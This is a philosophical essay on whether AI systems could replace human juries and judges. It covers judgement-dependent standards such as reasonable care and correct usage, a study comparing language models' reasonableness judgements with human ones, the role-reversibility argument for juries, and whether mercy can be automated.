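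*Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974) also shows that a jury's verdict does not settle whether a film is obscene. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed jurors to rely on the understanding of the community they came from, even though the trial judge had not said which community he meant. It still overturned a cinema manager's conviction for showing the film *Carnal Knowledge*. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of game. In an ordinary game, the scorer's ruling may be final, but the scorer is applying a rule and can misapply it. In a game Hart called "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Jurors deciding an obscenity case are like the scorer in the ordinary game, because they are applying a rule and can misapply it.

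Reasonable care is harder to classify. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) point out in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* that if a shop has to clean up a spill within a reasonable time, that could mean the time shops usually take or the time they should take. They cite a survey by Kevin Tobia in which people's idea of a reasonable amount tended to fall between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal.

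Courts have rejected the idea that "reasonable" just means "usual", which would let a whole industry make carelessness reasonable by being careless together. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tug companies did not supply radios either, but the judge, Learned Hand, wrote that an entire trade may lag behind what prudence requires.

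Wright's conditions raise a related difficulty. In one of his own examples, someone judges that a remark was culpably insensitive. A suitable judge of this would need sound moral views, but nobody can say which views are sound without presupposing moral facts, so the formula fails the independence condition. The same problem arises with a juror who thinks that pedestrians deserve whatever happens to them. If we exclude him because his idea of care is unreasonable, we have already assumed an answer about reasonable care. If we instead count any ordinary, attentive member of the community as suitable, we can't know just by thinking about it that such people will be right, as the tug owners' case shows.

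So reasonable care probably fails Wright's test, at least where "reasonable" means what people ought to do, but it may still depend partly on people's judgements. Suppose that in one town everyone thinks drivers should stop for anyone waiting at a crossing, and pedestrians step out without looking because they count on it. A driver who keeps going is careless there, though she might not be in a town where nobody expects her to stop. People's views about what drivers should do help to make it correct to call her careless, because pedestrians rely on drivers to act on those views.

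### Agreement in language

A better case for judgement-dependence is language. Nothing in nature makes "bored" the right word for someone who has lost interest in a lecture.

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in section 242 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that people who communicate in a language must agree in their judgements as well as in their definitions. He compared this to measuring, which is "partly determined by a certain constancy in results of measurement". If two people accept the same definition of a metre but get very different lengths whenever they measure the same table, they are not both measuring in metres. Similarly, two people who accepted a dictionary's definition of "bored" but never agreed about who is bored would not really share the word.

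In the section just before, Wittgenstein considers the objection that this makes human agreement decide what is true and false. He replies that people agree in the language they use, which is different from agreeing in their opinions. Jurors who agree about what "fired" means can disagree about who fired the shot, and they can all be wrong.

Saul Kripke developed these remarks in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should answer 5. Her past answers fit both functions, and any instructions she gave herself would contain words that a sceptic could also reinterpret. Her dispositions do not settle which function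 she meant either, since they include dispositions to make mistakes. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about her, considered in isolation, makes it true that she meant plus.

On Kripke's reading, a teacher may say that a child has learned to add once the child's answers agree often enough with those the teacher would give, and the child makes no bizarre errors such as answering 5. Other people can check the teacher in the same way. It makes sense to talk of following a rule against this background of mutual checking, and the teacher decides whether the child can join in.

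Kripke warned against taking this to mean that the correct sum is, by definition, whatever nearly everyone would answer. The teacher's approval does not make 68 + 57 equal 125. Many philosophers also reject Kripke's argument or deny that it is Wittgenstein's. A calculator could also check the child's answers against its own just as well as the teacher could. Kripke argues, however, that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer meant it to do. If the calculator printed 5 for this sum, people would send it for repair and go on adding as before.

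David Lewis was more exact about how a language depends on its speakers. For Lewis, a language in itself is a mathematical function that pairs sentences with meanings, as lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain. There are infinitely many such functions, including one that is like English except that "boring" and "bored" are swapped. Lewis explained why one of them is the language of a certain population by looking at what the people do. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes him as saying that a population uses a language by "a convention of truthfulness and trust" in it. Speakers try to say only what is true in that language, and hearers tend to believe them.

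A convention, in Lewis's sense, is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving on the left. Everyone does it and believes that the others do, which gives each driver a reason to do it. Driving on the right would have worked just as well. Lewis also required these facts to be common knowledge in the population.

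That last requirement seems too strong. In *Language Use Without Conventions*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that many French speakers come to believe that their language is completely innate. They would then deny that it is a convention, so by Lewis's definition they would no longer be using French, though they obviously would be. A weaker version of the account avoids this objection, since correct French still depends on what French speakers do and expect of one another, whatever they believe about the language.

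### "I am boring"

A bored student from Madrid says "I am boring" during an English lesson, and her teacher corrects this to "I am bored." Spanish marks the difference with the verb (*estoy aburrida* for "I am bored", *soy aburrida* for "I am boring"), while English marks it with the ending of the adjective. Her sentence was grammatical, but it meant that she bores other people. An English speaker who trusted her, as Lewis's convention requires, would have formed a false belief.

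The teacher's correction, which a machine can also make, depends on how English speakers use the two words, not on what he decides in class. If he had told her that "I am boring" was fine, he would have been wrong.

Then the student says, "I am bored of these exercises." The teacher hesitates. He learned to say "bored with", and some reference books still treat "bored of" as informal or incorrect. But plenty of younger speakers, including his daughter, say it without noticing. Suppose a machine told him how many speakers of each age used the phrase, and how quickly the numbers were rising. He might still hesitate, because usage has not yet settled the question he has to answer in class.

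As a speaker of English, the teacher also has a very small part in settling whether "bored of" is correct. If thousands of teachers stop correcting it, their students will say it with confidence and it will become more standard. If they all keep correcting it, the change may be slower. His response to "bored of" therefore slightly influences a practice that is still forming, whereas when he corrects "I am boring", he is reporting a practice that is already fixed.

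None of this makes the teacher indispensable. Probably the most useful thing he can tell the student is that many people say "bored of" but an examiner may mark it down, and a machine could tell her that too. His relationship with the student may be valuable in itself, but that would be a separate reason to keep him.

### Is teaching itself judgement-dependent?

Fisher and Tallant (2019), in *Might Teaching be Judgement Dependent?*, apply Wright's conditions to teaching. They ask what makes it true that someone is teaching, rather than just talking in front of a class. They suggest that someone is teaching if and only if a competent observer in ideal conditions would judge that they are. The observer must see and hear everyone clearly and have the same access as the learners to any materials, since a lecturer who keeps referring to a handout may not be teaching if the handout is blank.

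Two rival views make teaching depend on facts that such an observer can't see. One is that a person is teaching if they intend to teach. Fisher and Tallant object that robots and AI systems already fill the role of teacher in some settings and have no intentions, "at least, not yet". The other is that a person has taught someone if that person has learned from them. But Fisher and Tallant say they have taught classes in which nobody learned anything, and a child who slips on an icy puddle learns what a pulled muscle feels like without anybody teaching her. They tentatively conclude that teaching appears to satisfy Wright's conditions.

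Acting poses a problem for Fisher and Tallant's view. Two actors on a film set might perform a Spanish lesson so convincingly that an observer with a perfect view judges that one is teaching the other. But if both are already fluent in Spanish and are only reciting lines, no teaching seems to have taken place. Fisher and Tallant could add that the observer must know it is a performance, but then what the actors are really doing would matter after all. They reject this kind of objection by appealing to intuition, and think that what goes on in people's heads is irrelevant.

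Even if they are right, their thesis does not support human teachers in particular. It relies on an observer's judgement, and the observer may judge that a machine is teaching. Their argument against the intention view relies on the premise that machines can already fill a teacher's role. Observers could also settle whether something counts as teaching without settling whether "bored of" counts as correct English.

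### The perfect predictor

Suppose a machine could predict a community's judgements perfectly. Given the facts of an accident, it would predict what ordinary people there would think of the driver's care if they knew everything relevant and considered it properly. Given a phrase, it would predict whether competent speakers accept it. If human judgements determine what is correct, this machine's answers would always be correct.

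Paint shops already do something similar with colour, the standard example of a judgement-dependent quality. A customer brings in a chip of old paint, a device measures the light it reflects, and the shop mixes a matching tin. No one insists that a person with normal eyesight match the paint. The shop still relies on human judgements, because the international standard behind such measurements, which dates from 1931, is based on colour-matching experiments with 17 people.

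Current AI models do not perfectly predict what people find reasonable, though they come fairly close on some questions. Patel and colleagues put 25 questions to 26 models, 20 times each, and compared their answers with those of 500 people. The questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how long a police traffic stop should take. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal.

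Most of the models' answers fell within the human range. On two questions, about building delays and inappropriate comments by a co-worker, models and people did not differ significantly. But on 20 of the 25 questions the spread of answers differed significantly, mostly because the models agreed with one another much more than people did. For example, the models nearly always answered 24 hours when asked about a landlord's notice. Patel and colleagues say that the models treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Some may have learned the answer from an actual rule, since California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice.

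The models were also more favourable to the government and to companies. The median human answer allowed six weeks before a criminal trial, and the median model answer allowed twelve. For detaining an immigrant before deportation, the median was 10 days for humans and 90 for models. Patel and colleagues write that no typical answer from the models was "wildly divergent" from the human one, which is hard to accept when the detention medians differ ninefold. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, and their study gives no reason to think that later models could not close such gaps.

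If a community's judgements set the standard, a machine that knew them would have an advantage over a jury. Judgement-dependence means that the community as a whole cannot be mistaken, but a jury still can, because twelve people are a small sample. Suppose that 60% of a community would find a film patently offensive and 40% would not. If a court picks twelve people at random and each votes according to their own reaction, at least seven will side with the community's majority only about 67% of the time. They will split evenly about 18% of the time, and at least seven will take the minority view about 16% of the time. Real jurors are supposed to estimate their neighbours' views and discuss them, which may help, but a perfect predictor would report the 60% every time.

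Someone would still have to tell the machine which community to predict. Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. A perfect predictor could model any group equally well, but predicting people more accurately would not settle whether an obscenity case should follow the views of a town, a state or the whole country. In the United States, courts and legislatures make that choice, which the machine could then apply.

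### Why not take a poll?

The legal scholar Robert Post thinks that replacing a jury with an opinion poll of the community would miss the point of having a jury. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) reports that Post compares AI decisions to those of a jury that avoids its responsibility to decide what is reasonable by polling the people around it.

A poll of people who have read two sentences about an accident is a poor substitute for a jury that has heard the evidence and argued about it. But a perfect predictor could report what people would think after doing the same, so Post's objection must be that even a perfect report of people's judgements is not itself a judgement.

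This view has some merit. A juror who asks whether a driver took reasonable care is working out what people may demand of one another on the road. She may consider what her neighbours think, and Abiri cites Hannah Arendt's idea of an "enlarged mentality", in which a person takes other people's perspectives into account when judging. But the juror does not have to adopt the majority's view. If every juror only tried to guess what the others would say, nobody would answer the question about the driver. Some people have to answer it directly before a poll or a machine can report an answer.

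This argument shows that some people must make judgements of their own, but not that the jurors in a particular case must be among them. Whether a court can condemn someone without reaching its own judgement for its own reasons is a separate question about what a verdict is.

Post's comparison also creates a difficulty for arguments that rely on judgement-dependence. If reasonable care is simply whatever the community would say it is, a poll or a perfect predictor would be enough to identify it. But if the community's considered view could be wrong, reasonable care is to that extent independent of people's judgements, and a machine might identify it more accurately than they do.

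### Prediction needs a living practice

A machine that predicts human judgements needs people to keep making them. Abiri discusses Delphi, a system for making moral judgements that researchers trained on more than 1.7 million judgements from people across the United States. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Stader, who objects that Delphi refers to a fixed set of data and not to "a constantly changing lifeworld", the everyday world that people share and keep altering. Fixed data would hardly matter for colour, and the paint shop can go on using a standard from 1931. But language and community standards change, so a machine that learned them from people in 2026 would need to learn them again from people in 2046.

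A perfect machine will keep up with changes in what counts as correct, but only if people keep talking and judging. Most of that talking and judging does not depend on courts or classrooms. If a society abolished both juries and language teachers, people would still complain about bad drivers, and the phrase "bored of" would still spread or die out.

Jury deliberation is different, because very few people outside a courtroom spend two days hearing about one accident and then try to reach agreement with eleven strangers. If machines replaced all juries by predicting what they would decide, the machines would eventually be predicting the outcome of something nobody did any more. A court could avoid this by sending, say, one case in fifty to a jury and using those verdicts to keep the machine up to date, but the defendants in the other forty-nine would still have no human jury.

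A defender of juries might answer that only actual judgements, not predicted ones, make an answer correct. Wright's formula is compatible with this view, since it covers only cases in which the conditions for judging actually hold. Rawls's example of fair bets also supports it, because the players must actually place the bets for the outcome to be fair. But most people think that a tomato in a dark cellar is red even though nobody is looking at it, which suggests that correctness does not always require an actual judgement.

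The tomato is the better comparison for reasonable care. A driver has to be able to take reasonable care while she is driving, months before any jury meets. If the jury's verdict were what made her driving careless, she would have had no standard to meet on the road. The community's expectations already existed when she drove, and a machine could report them.

### Machines as speakers

So far, people have set the standard for correct usage and machines have been trained to match it, but this may change. Machines now write a large share of what many people read, and learners pick up phrases from this text. If a popular chatbot always writes "bored with", it may slow the spread of "bored of" more than teachers could.

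Influencing a language does not by itself make something a member of its speech community, the people whose shared usage sustains the language. The printing press did a lot to standardise English spelling, but nobody counts it as a speaker. On Lewis's account, members try to speak truly, trust what others say, and act on their beliefs about one another. If Fisher and Tallant are right that machines lack intentions, machines do not meet these conditions. But Schwarz's objection suggests that Lewis demanded too much even of human beings, and relaxing the conditions to include the French speakers with odd theories may make it harder to exclude machines.

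Post denies that the question is open. He thinks judges must take part in the community that their judgements help to form, and he writes that an AI "cannot be a member of any human community". If membership means being human, the claim about AI is true by definition, but it doesn't show whether a machine's usage could count. Membership could also mean taking part in the exchanges through which people adjust their words and expectations. Machines already do some of this, since people ask them what a phrase means, argue with the answer, and sometimes change how they speak.

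If machines do become speakers whose usage counts, a competent speaker of English need not be human, and the argument from language no longer supports human teachers even in general. Machines' predictions could also make themselves true. If landlords and tenants all ask a chatbot how much notice is reasonable and it always answers 24 hours, they will come to expect 24 hours, and a later survey will confirm the chatbot's answer. This would be an example of the shift in values that Re and Solow-Niederman forecast for machine judges. Someone who preferred the older, more varied expectations could object to the change, but not on the ground that the machine was inaccurate.

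If only people's usage and judgements settle what is correct, a society has to leave people enough room to talk, argue and change their minds, or its machines will have nothing to be accurate about. That is a reason to keep human judgement going somewhere, and perhaps to keep some juries, but it does not give a particular defendant a claim to a human jury. What people think makes no difference to whether she was the one at the window, and the court could use the machine to learn her neighbours' considered view of whether she used reasonable force. The student from Madrid is in a similar position, because millions of people she will never meet maintain the distinction between "bored" and "boring", whoever corrects her English.

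## Being judged by someone who could be judged in turn

A defendant who claims a right to a human jury has to base the claim on something in her relation to the people who judge her. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that what matters is that those people could be judged in turn. They set their argument in an imagined 2049, when machines judge more accurately and consistently than people, so they cannot rest their case on machine errors.

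Their answer is role-reversibility, the condition that the person judging and the person judged could have been in each other's place. A shopkeeper on the jury in a burglary trial is subject to the burglary law herself, unlike a machine that took her seat. If she broke into a house next year, twelve other people would decide her case, and the man she is judging today might be one of them if she acquits him.

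### Self-rule among equals

Citizens of a democracy make the laws that bind them, at least through the people they elect. But before a law against burglary can be applied to anyone, somebody has to decide that a particular person broke it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that citizens still govern themselves at this stage if the person who decides is also bound by the law.

Frank Pasquale (2019), in a review for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new work, quotes the paper under review on how jurors and defendants should be able to see a trial. The juror should be able to say that the decision reflects constraints "we have decided to impose on ourselves", and that another person just happens to be the one who must answer to them. The defendant should be able to say that the citizens run this process themselves, and that somebody else just happens to be carrying it out.

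On this view, applying the same rule with the same result can be a different act depending on who applies it. Suppose a king fines a man 200 crowns for taking a deer from a forest, and in a neighbouring republic a man pays the same fine after a jury convicts him under a law with the same wording. The king owns the forests and answers to no court, so he cannot truthfully call the fine a constraint that "we" impose on ourselves. He is ruling a subject, while the jurors are taking part in ruling themselves. A machine that always reached the jury's verdict would be in the king's position, because no court could convict it under the law it applied.

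The comparison with a king fails in one respect, because a machine need not have wishes of its own or a rank to defend. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automated government decisions can bring a society closer to freedom and equality for a similar reason. The theories they draw on define freedom and equality as the absence of human domination and hierarchy, and officials have less power over people when they have no discretion. Four housemates who take turns to wash up are equals because each of them serves the others. If they buy a dishwasher, none of them serves another, and they remain equals even though the dishwasher is never served in return.

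Whether a court is like a dishwasher depends on what self-rule means. An impartial machine may secure it better than a jury if it only means that no person has arbitrary power over another. But if citizens must do the ruling, they lose some self-rule when they stop deciding cases, even though they could still write the laws the machine applied and vote to switch it off. Speed cameras suggest that people can accept this arrangement in small matters. Legislators pay the same fines as other drivers, and hardly anyone feels governed by the camera, though a driver who disputes the ticket can still take it to a court run by people.

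### A jury of peers

In Magna Carta (1215), King John promised to imprison no free man except by "the lawful judgment of his peers" or by the law of the land. The barons who forced him to promise this wanted to be judged by men of their own rank. Courts no longer choose jurors by rank, and they don't match jurors to the defendant's occupation. Under role-reversibility, a defendant's peers are the people who could have been in the dock instead, which is a meaning that suits a democracy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to preserve it, though they do not claim that it is why jury trials began, "at least, not in any strong sense".

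This argument would explain why courts bring in ordinary people for only a week or two. A judge who has heard burglary cases for twenty years may see a familiar type in every defendant. Jurors respond to the task "as humans, not as officials", in a passage that Pasquale quotes, and this is supposed to have value even when a judge sitting alone would have reached the same verdict. Without that last claim, Huq could reply that a machine doesn't grow tired of hearing similar cases either.

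This account does not require a juror to be human. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson write that the legal system will be ready for "robo-jurors and robo-judges" when it has "robo-defendants". In *Strauder v. West Virginia* (1880), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that kept Black men off juries. The Court described a defendant's peers as people with "the same legal status in society", and a legislature could give a machine a legal status.

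But letting courts prosecute machines would not put machine jurors in the same position as human ones. Companies can already be prosecuted, and nobody proposes that they serve on juries. Pasquale cites a warning by Joanna Bryson and two colleagues that companies could use robots with legal personality as "liability shields", and adds that a court cannot truly punish a robot that feels no dismay at losing its liberty or its assets. Its makers could program it to look remorseful when jailed. The reversal of roles would then be a pretence, because a robot juror would have nothing to fear from being tried itself.

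Brennan-Marquez and Henderson concede that other considerations can outweigh role-reversibility, so a large enough gain in accuracy might still justify using a machine, and that present courts often lack it. In the United States, federal courts and many states bar people with felony convictions from juries, which excludes most of those who know what it is like to stand trial. More than nine in ten convictions follow a guilty plea, so no juror hears those cases. Anyone who values role-reversibility has reason to object to these practices now, and loses much less if a machine replaces a plea bargain than if it replaces a jury.

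### What the reversal is for

The US Army expects the soldiers who pack its parachutes to be ready to jump with one they have packed. The purpose is to make them careful, since they may have to trust their own work, so nobody would insist on the same requirement for a machine that packed parachutes without ever making a mistake.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, gives a reply of this kind. On this view too, role-reversibility is an ideal of democratic government, but a formal one that serves substantive ends. A democracy may need it to reach those ends while humans judge one another, but may not need it once AI judges replace them, because AI judges may reach the same ends in another way. More generally, Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that formal and substantive ideals often go together only because of present circumstances,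 so when a new technology changes those circumstances, we have to examine each ideal separately.

This is not a general defence of AI judges, since Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* argues that they cannot decide for the right sort of reasons. But it is a strong reply to role-reversibility. Judges might become careless or cruel if the law could never be applied to them, and knowing that it could helps to restrain them. Pasquale quotes the claim that role-reversibility is necessary for decision-makers "to take the process seriously". This reason is instrumental, and it depends on the risk of error, so it would not apply to a machine that was never careless or cruel.

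Self-rule is harder to treat this way. If the end is for citizens themselves to govern when a law is applied to a person, then their judging is part of that end, much as the cellist's playing is part of the quartet's. A machine that judged in their place could not achieve the same end, because the citizens would not be doing the judging. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have this kind of value in mind when they write that role-reversibility "still has intrinsic value" even if it makes decisions no more accurate.

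Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply by asking what is good about citizens doing the judging if a machine would protect them equally well from tyranny and carelessness. If a defender of role-reversibility names some further benefit, the same question arises about that benefit. But the defender can instead say that it is simply good for equals to govern themselves, and everyone who values anything eventually has to name something they value for its own sake. So the reply shows that much of role-reversibility's appeal came from the dangers of human judges, but not that its value is only instrumental. A defender who no longer relies on those dangers is left with a rather abstract good to offer the woman on trial.

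### Judges who could hardly be defendants

Judges and jurors sometimes decide cases of a kind they will never face themselves. In England, only a mother can commit infanticide, the killing of a baby under twelve months old while the balance of the mother's mind is disturbed, yet men sit on the juries that try these cases. An immigration judge who decides whether to deport a foreigner is a citizen, so the state cannot deport her. Other judges are subject to a law but will never be charged under it. The novelist Anatole France joked in 1894 that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. A judge who owns a large house will never face that charge, although she is as liable to it as anyone.

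Whether the principle excludes these people depends on what "could have been" means. On a strict reading, a judge must have a real prospect of facing the same charge. That rules out the man as a judge in the infanticide trial, and probably the homeowner as a judge in the case of the man under the bridge. A court that applied this reading would have trouble finding a jury for a crime that few people are ever tempted to commit.

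On a loose reading, the judge need only be someone who might have lived a life that put them in the defendant's place. A male judge might have been born a woman, and an immigration judge might have been born abroad. Every human being passes this test, but it is hard to see why a machine fails it, since its makers might have given it a body, feelings and legal duties. Someone could add that only human lives count, but then judges would qualify because they are human rather than because of role-reversibility, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would have no reason to admit robot jurors under any conditions.

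An intermediate reading of the requirement works better. The judge must live under the same body of law as the defendant, and a court must be able to try and punish the judge for breaking it. A man on an infanticide jury meets this requirement because other parts of homicide law bind him, even though the infanticide offence does not. A king does not meet it because no court can try and punish him, and a machine will not meet it until a court can really punish one.

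The immigration judge also fails the test of role-reversibility, at least in deportation cases. This may count in the principle's favour, though some people will count it against. Citizens who deport foreigners use a power that nobody can turn on them, under laws the foreigners had no vote on, and role-reversibility clearly explains why that is troubling. Because the human judge fails the test, the principle gives no reason to prefer one to a machine. An asylum seeker, who may win or lose depending on which judge the court assigns, would give up no role-reversibility by choosing the machine.

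The middle reading suits the argument about self-rule, but it does not require the judge to understand anything about the defendant. The judge with the large house would be legally liable for theft but may have no idea what it is like to be hungry. A separate question is whether judges can give proper weight to the fact that a defendant is a person, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect. Mercy seems to depend more on some understanding of the defendant's position than on the judge's legal liability.

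### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later extended their argument from self-rule to mercy. They write that "role-reversibility facilitates mercy", that a humane legal system cannot do without mercy, and that nobody could automate it "even in principle". Mercy means treating someone less harshly than they deserve or the law allows, when they have no right to that leniency. A juror who thinks "that could have been me" may be more willing to spare someone. Chakravarti writes in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026) that jurors do imagine how it would feel to be in the defendant's position.

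Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject in a lecture on February 11, 2026. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, he accepted that machines may help produce more consistent or more just outcomes. But he argued that the merciful part of judging will be "far harder to automate", because justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. The quoted phrase, which may be the law school's wording, does not go as far as calling automation impossible.

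A judge can show mercy in the strict sense only after knowing the just sentence. The philosopher John Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, separates mercy from equity, which corrects a general rule when the rule produces an unjust result, though people often call both mercy. For centuries the English crown used its power of mercy to spare people who had killed by accident, because the law of murder did not distinguish them from people who had killed on purpose. The accidental killers did not deserve to hang, so sparing them was just, and a machine that knew exactly what everyone deserved would spare them too.

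Tasioulas describes four typical grounds for punishing an offender less than he deserves. The offender may have had a terrible upbringing, or may have acted under unusual pressure. He may already be suffering some misfortune that punishment would make unbearable, or he may have sincerely repented and changed. In one of Tasioulas's examples, a father breaks a law that requires smoke detectors, and his whole family dies in a fire that they would probably have survived if he had fitted one. His grief doesn't reduce his guilt. But if punishment is meant to make him recognize that he did wrong, it is cruel to insist on the full amount when he can think of nothing else.

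Tasioulas says that mercy may come from the thought "There but for the grace of God go I", and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson describe the effect of role-reversibility in almost the same words. But a juror who has this thought may mean either that she could have faced the same court or that she could have lost her own children in a fire. For Tasioulas, mercy responds to misfortunes that one can regard as evils "that could befall oneself" or those one is close to, and a person can be vulnerable to such misfortunes without being vulnerable to judgement by the same court.

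Seneca, one of the philosophers Henderson and Brennan-Marquez draw on, helps show the difference. He wrote his essay on mercy for the young emperor Nero and, as Tasioulas notes, called mercy the virtue that "most becomes emperors". No court could try an emperor, but an emperor who had buried a child might still spare the bereaved father out of compassion. His mercy would not come from role-reversibility in the sense that self-rule requires. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez can accept this, since they claim only that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, and they could add that rulers above the law have often pardoned people to show off their grandeur. Still, a machine's inability to be merciful would then have a different explanation from the one they gave for juries. The machine would lack mercy because nothing bad can happen to it, not because it is outside the criminal law.

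### Two acquittals

Jury nullification is a jury's acquittal of a defendant it believes guilty under the law. Jurors can do this because they don't have to give reasons and, in the United States, the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal. Judges try to prevent it. *Mercy in Context* (Gray, 2024) quotes model instructions for American federal courts that require jurors to apply the law "whether you agree with the law or not".

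Suppose a prosecutor charges the father who never fitted the smoke detector. The jurors agree that he broke the law, but when one asks what purpose a conviction would serve, nobody has an answer, and they acquit him.

In September 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam of murdering Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old. A few months later, the two men described the killing to a magazine. If the jurors believed the men were guilty, as many historians think, the acquittal was also jury nullification.

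The court record would look the same in both cases, and only the jurors' reasons would differ. Tasioulas holds that leniency is mercy only when people show it out of concern for the wrongdoer's plight. He lists several other motives for leniency, including bribes, fear of the powerful and "condonation of their crimes". The jurors in Mississippi were not responding to any misfortune suffered by Bryant and Milam, so their leniency was not mercy.

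Role-reversibility separates the cases less well. The jurors could all too easily imagine themselves in Bryant's and Milam's place, but could not, or did not care to, imagine being Till or his mother. The principle concerns only the person judging and the person being judged, so a jury can satisfy it while treating the victim as if he did not matter.

A defender can answer that the court failed the test in another way. Black residents of the county could be defendants but never jurors, because officials kept them off the voting rolls from which the court chose its juries. A system like that isn't self-rule among equals, whoever is on trial. This is a good answer about Mississippi in 1955, but it doesn't help with a fairly selected jury that acquits a man because it despises the people he attacked.

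Bowers (2024), in *Mercy in Extremis, In-Group Bias, and Stranger Blindness*, gives a psychological explanation of why sympathy is so unreliable. When people see somebody as a stranger, they find it harder to recognise that the person may merit mercy. But Bowers also defends a decision that came close to nullification. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, doctors and nurses at a stranded hospital probably ended the lives of several patients. A grand jury, which decides whether a case should go to trial, refused to indict one of the doctors. Bowers thinks it was right to rely on something like a "presumption of mercy", because criminal courts are badly equipped to judge conduct in such extreme circumstances.

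### Mercy as unequal treatment

Gray uses an example to show where mercy's critics and defenders disagree. A court has convicted a woman of premeditated murder, and the law requires a sentence of fifty years. Her lawyer asks for less because she once won a medal for bravery in the army, which has nothing to do with the murder.

The legal scholar Dan Markel, one of mercy's leading critics, would refuse because the woman would get less punishment than she deserves while other murderers served their full sentences. He would also object that the judge was overriding the result of a democratic process and lowering the standing of the victim. Defenders such as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would at least listen. They think criminal law is narrowly concerned with one act and one state of mind, and that a judge should consider the person's whole life, as a reader of a novel does. Gray notes that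 the two sides usually agree about the facts and what the law requires, but disagree about whether anything outside the law should count.

The philosopher Ross Harrison objects that mercy violates the rule of treating like cases alike, because if mercy means anything, it means that a judge may spare one offender and punish another in identical circumstances. Tasioulas replies that Harrison is describing caprice. The four grounds for mercy can recur, so a judge who spares one bereaved father should spare the next. Tasioulas even thinks that a judge who is right to show mercy normally has a duty to show it, since a mere permission could hardly release her from her duty to impose a just sentence. The offender has at most a right to present a case for mercy, not a right to receive it, because the judge must gamble on whether his repentance is sincere.

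Sometimes, though, neither justice nor mercy outweighs the other. A stern judge and a gentle judge may then give the same offender different sentences without either making a mistake. Tasioulas points out that the offender who gets the stern judge serves only what he deserves, and would have served it anyway in a system without mercy. Tasioulas admits that this does not remove the complaint entirely, because something as important as a prison sentence still depends on the judge's temperament, and that may itself be disrespectful to the offender.

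The complaint is much stronger when the differences follow a pattern. *When Mercy Discriminates* (Barkow, 2024) opens with the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis's remark that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted it in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), when it rejected Warren McCleskey's challenge to the death penalty in Georgia. A study by David Baldus and colleagues had found that defendants who killed a white victim were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as similar defendants who killed a Black victim. The Court assumed the findings were valid and still ruled against McCleskey. It would be deeply wrong to tell a man on death row that he has lost nothing when he would probably have lived if his victim had been Black.

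We can't decide what to do about this by appealing to equality alone, because a state could also achieve equality by executing everyone. In an essay in memory of Markel, Hessick (2026) disputes Markel's commitment to equal treatment, which also led him to criticise indeterminate sentencing (prison terms whose exact length a court leaves open). Someone who values leniency will want to distribute it more fairly, and a machine seems well suited to that task.

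### Could a machine be merciful?

A machine could work out the just sentence in every case and then cancel one sentence in twenty at random. This would rule out favouritism and give Black and white prisoners the same chance of release. But an unrepentant swindler would be as likely to go free as the bereaved father, and the swindler's release would be due to luck rather than anyone's compassion. If mercy is leniency for the right reasons, random cancellation is not mercy, because there is no reason for choosing one prisoner over another.

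*The Compassionate Computer* (2023), a book chapter about sentencing algorithms, divides mercy into two kinds. "Justice mercy" is leniency for reasons a court can include when calculating a proportionate punishment, such as prison being exceptionally hard on a sick man. Programmers can write this kind into a deductive algorithm, which applies stated rules. "Pure mercy" is unpredictable and departs from justice, but the chapter argues that an inductive algorithm, which learns from examples, could incorporate it too, at least to some extent.

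An algorithm that learned pure mercy from Georgia's courts would have learned to give more weight to white victims than to Black ones. Assuming that the algorithm is accurate means assuming that its designers removed this bias. To do that, they would have had to decide which acts of leniency in the records were mercy and which were prejudice, but the records do not include the jurors' reasons.

The rule-bound version raises a problem for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez. If mercy has grounds that recur from case to case, a sufficiently accurate machine could recognise them and reduce the sentence. If it has no such grounds, Harrison is right that it is caprice, and a legal system has little reason to preserve it. Tasioulas thinks that mercy has grounds, and he suggests legal rules to govern it when justice and mercy conflict and neither outweighs the other. He worries that such rules would make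 judges act against their moral character. A machine has no moral character, so on this point it would suit his proposal better than a judge.

Their best reply is that mercy requires more than responding to the right facts. A bank's software may write off a widow's debt because she meets the conditions of its hardship policy. She is much better off, but the software has not been charitable to her. A machine that released the father because his suffering exceeded some threshold would be lenient in the same way. If mercy includes concern for the person, no rule can supply that concern, and a machine that lacks it cannot show mercy, however well it chooses whom to spare. This makes the claim that mercy cannot be automated more plausible but also narrower. A machine could still provide the leniency, and only machines that cannot care about anyone would be incapable of mercy.

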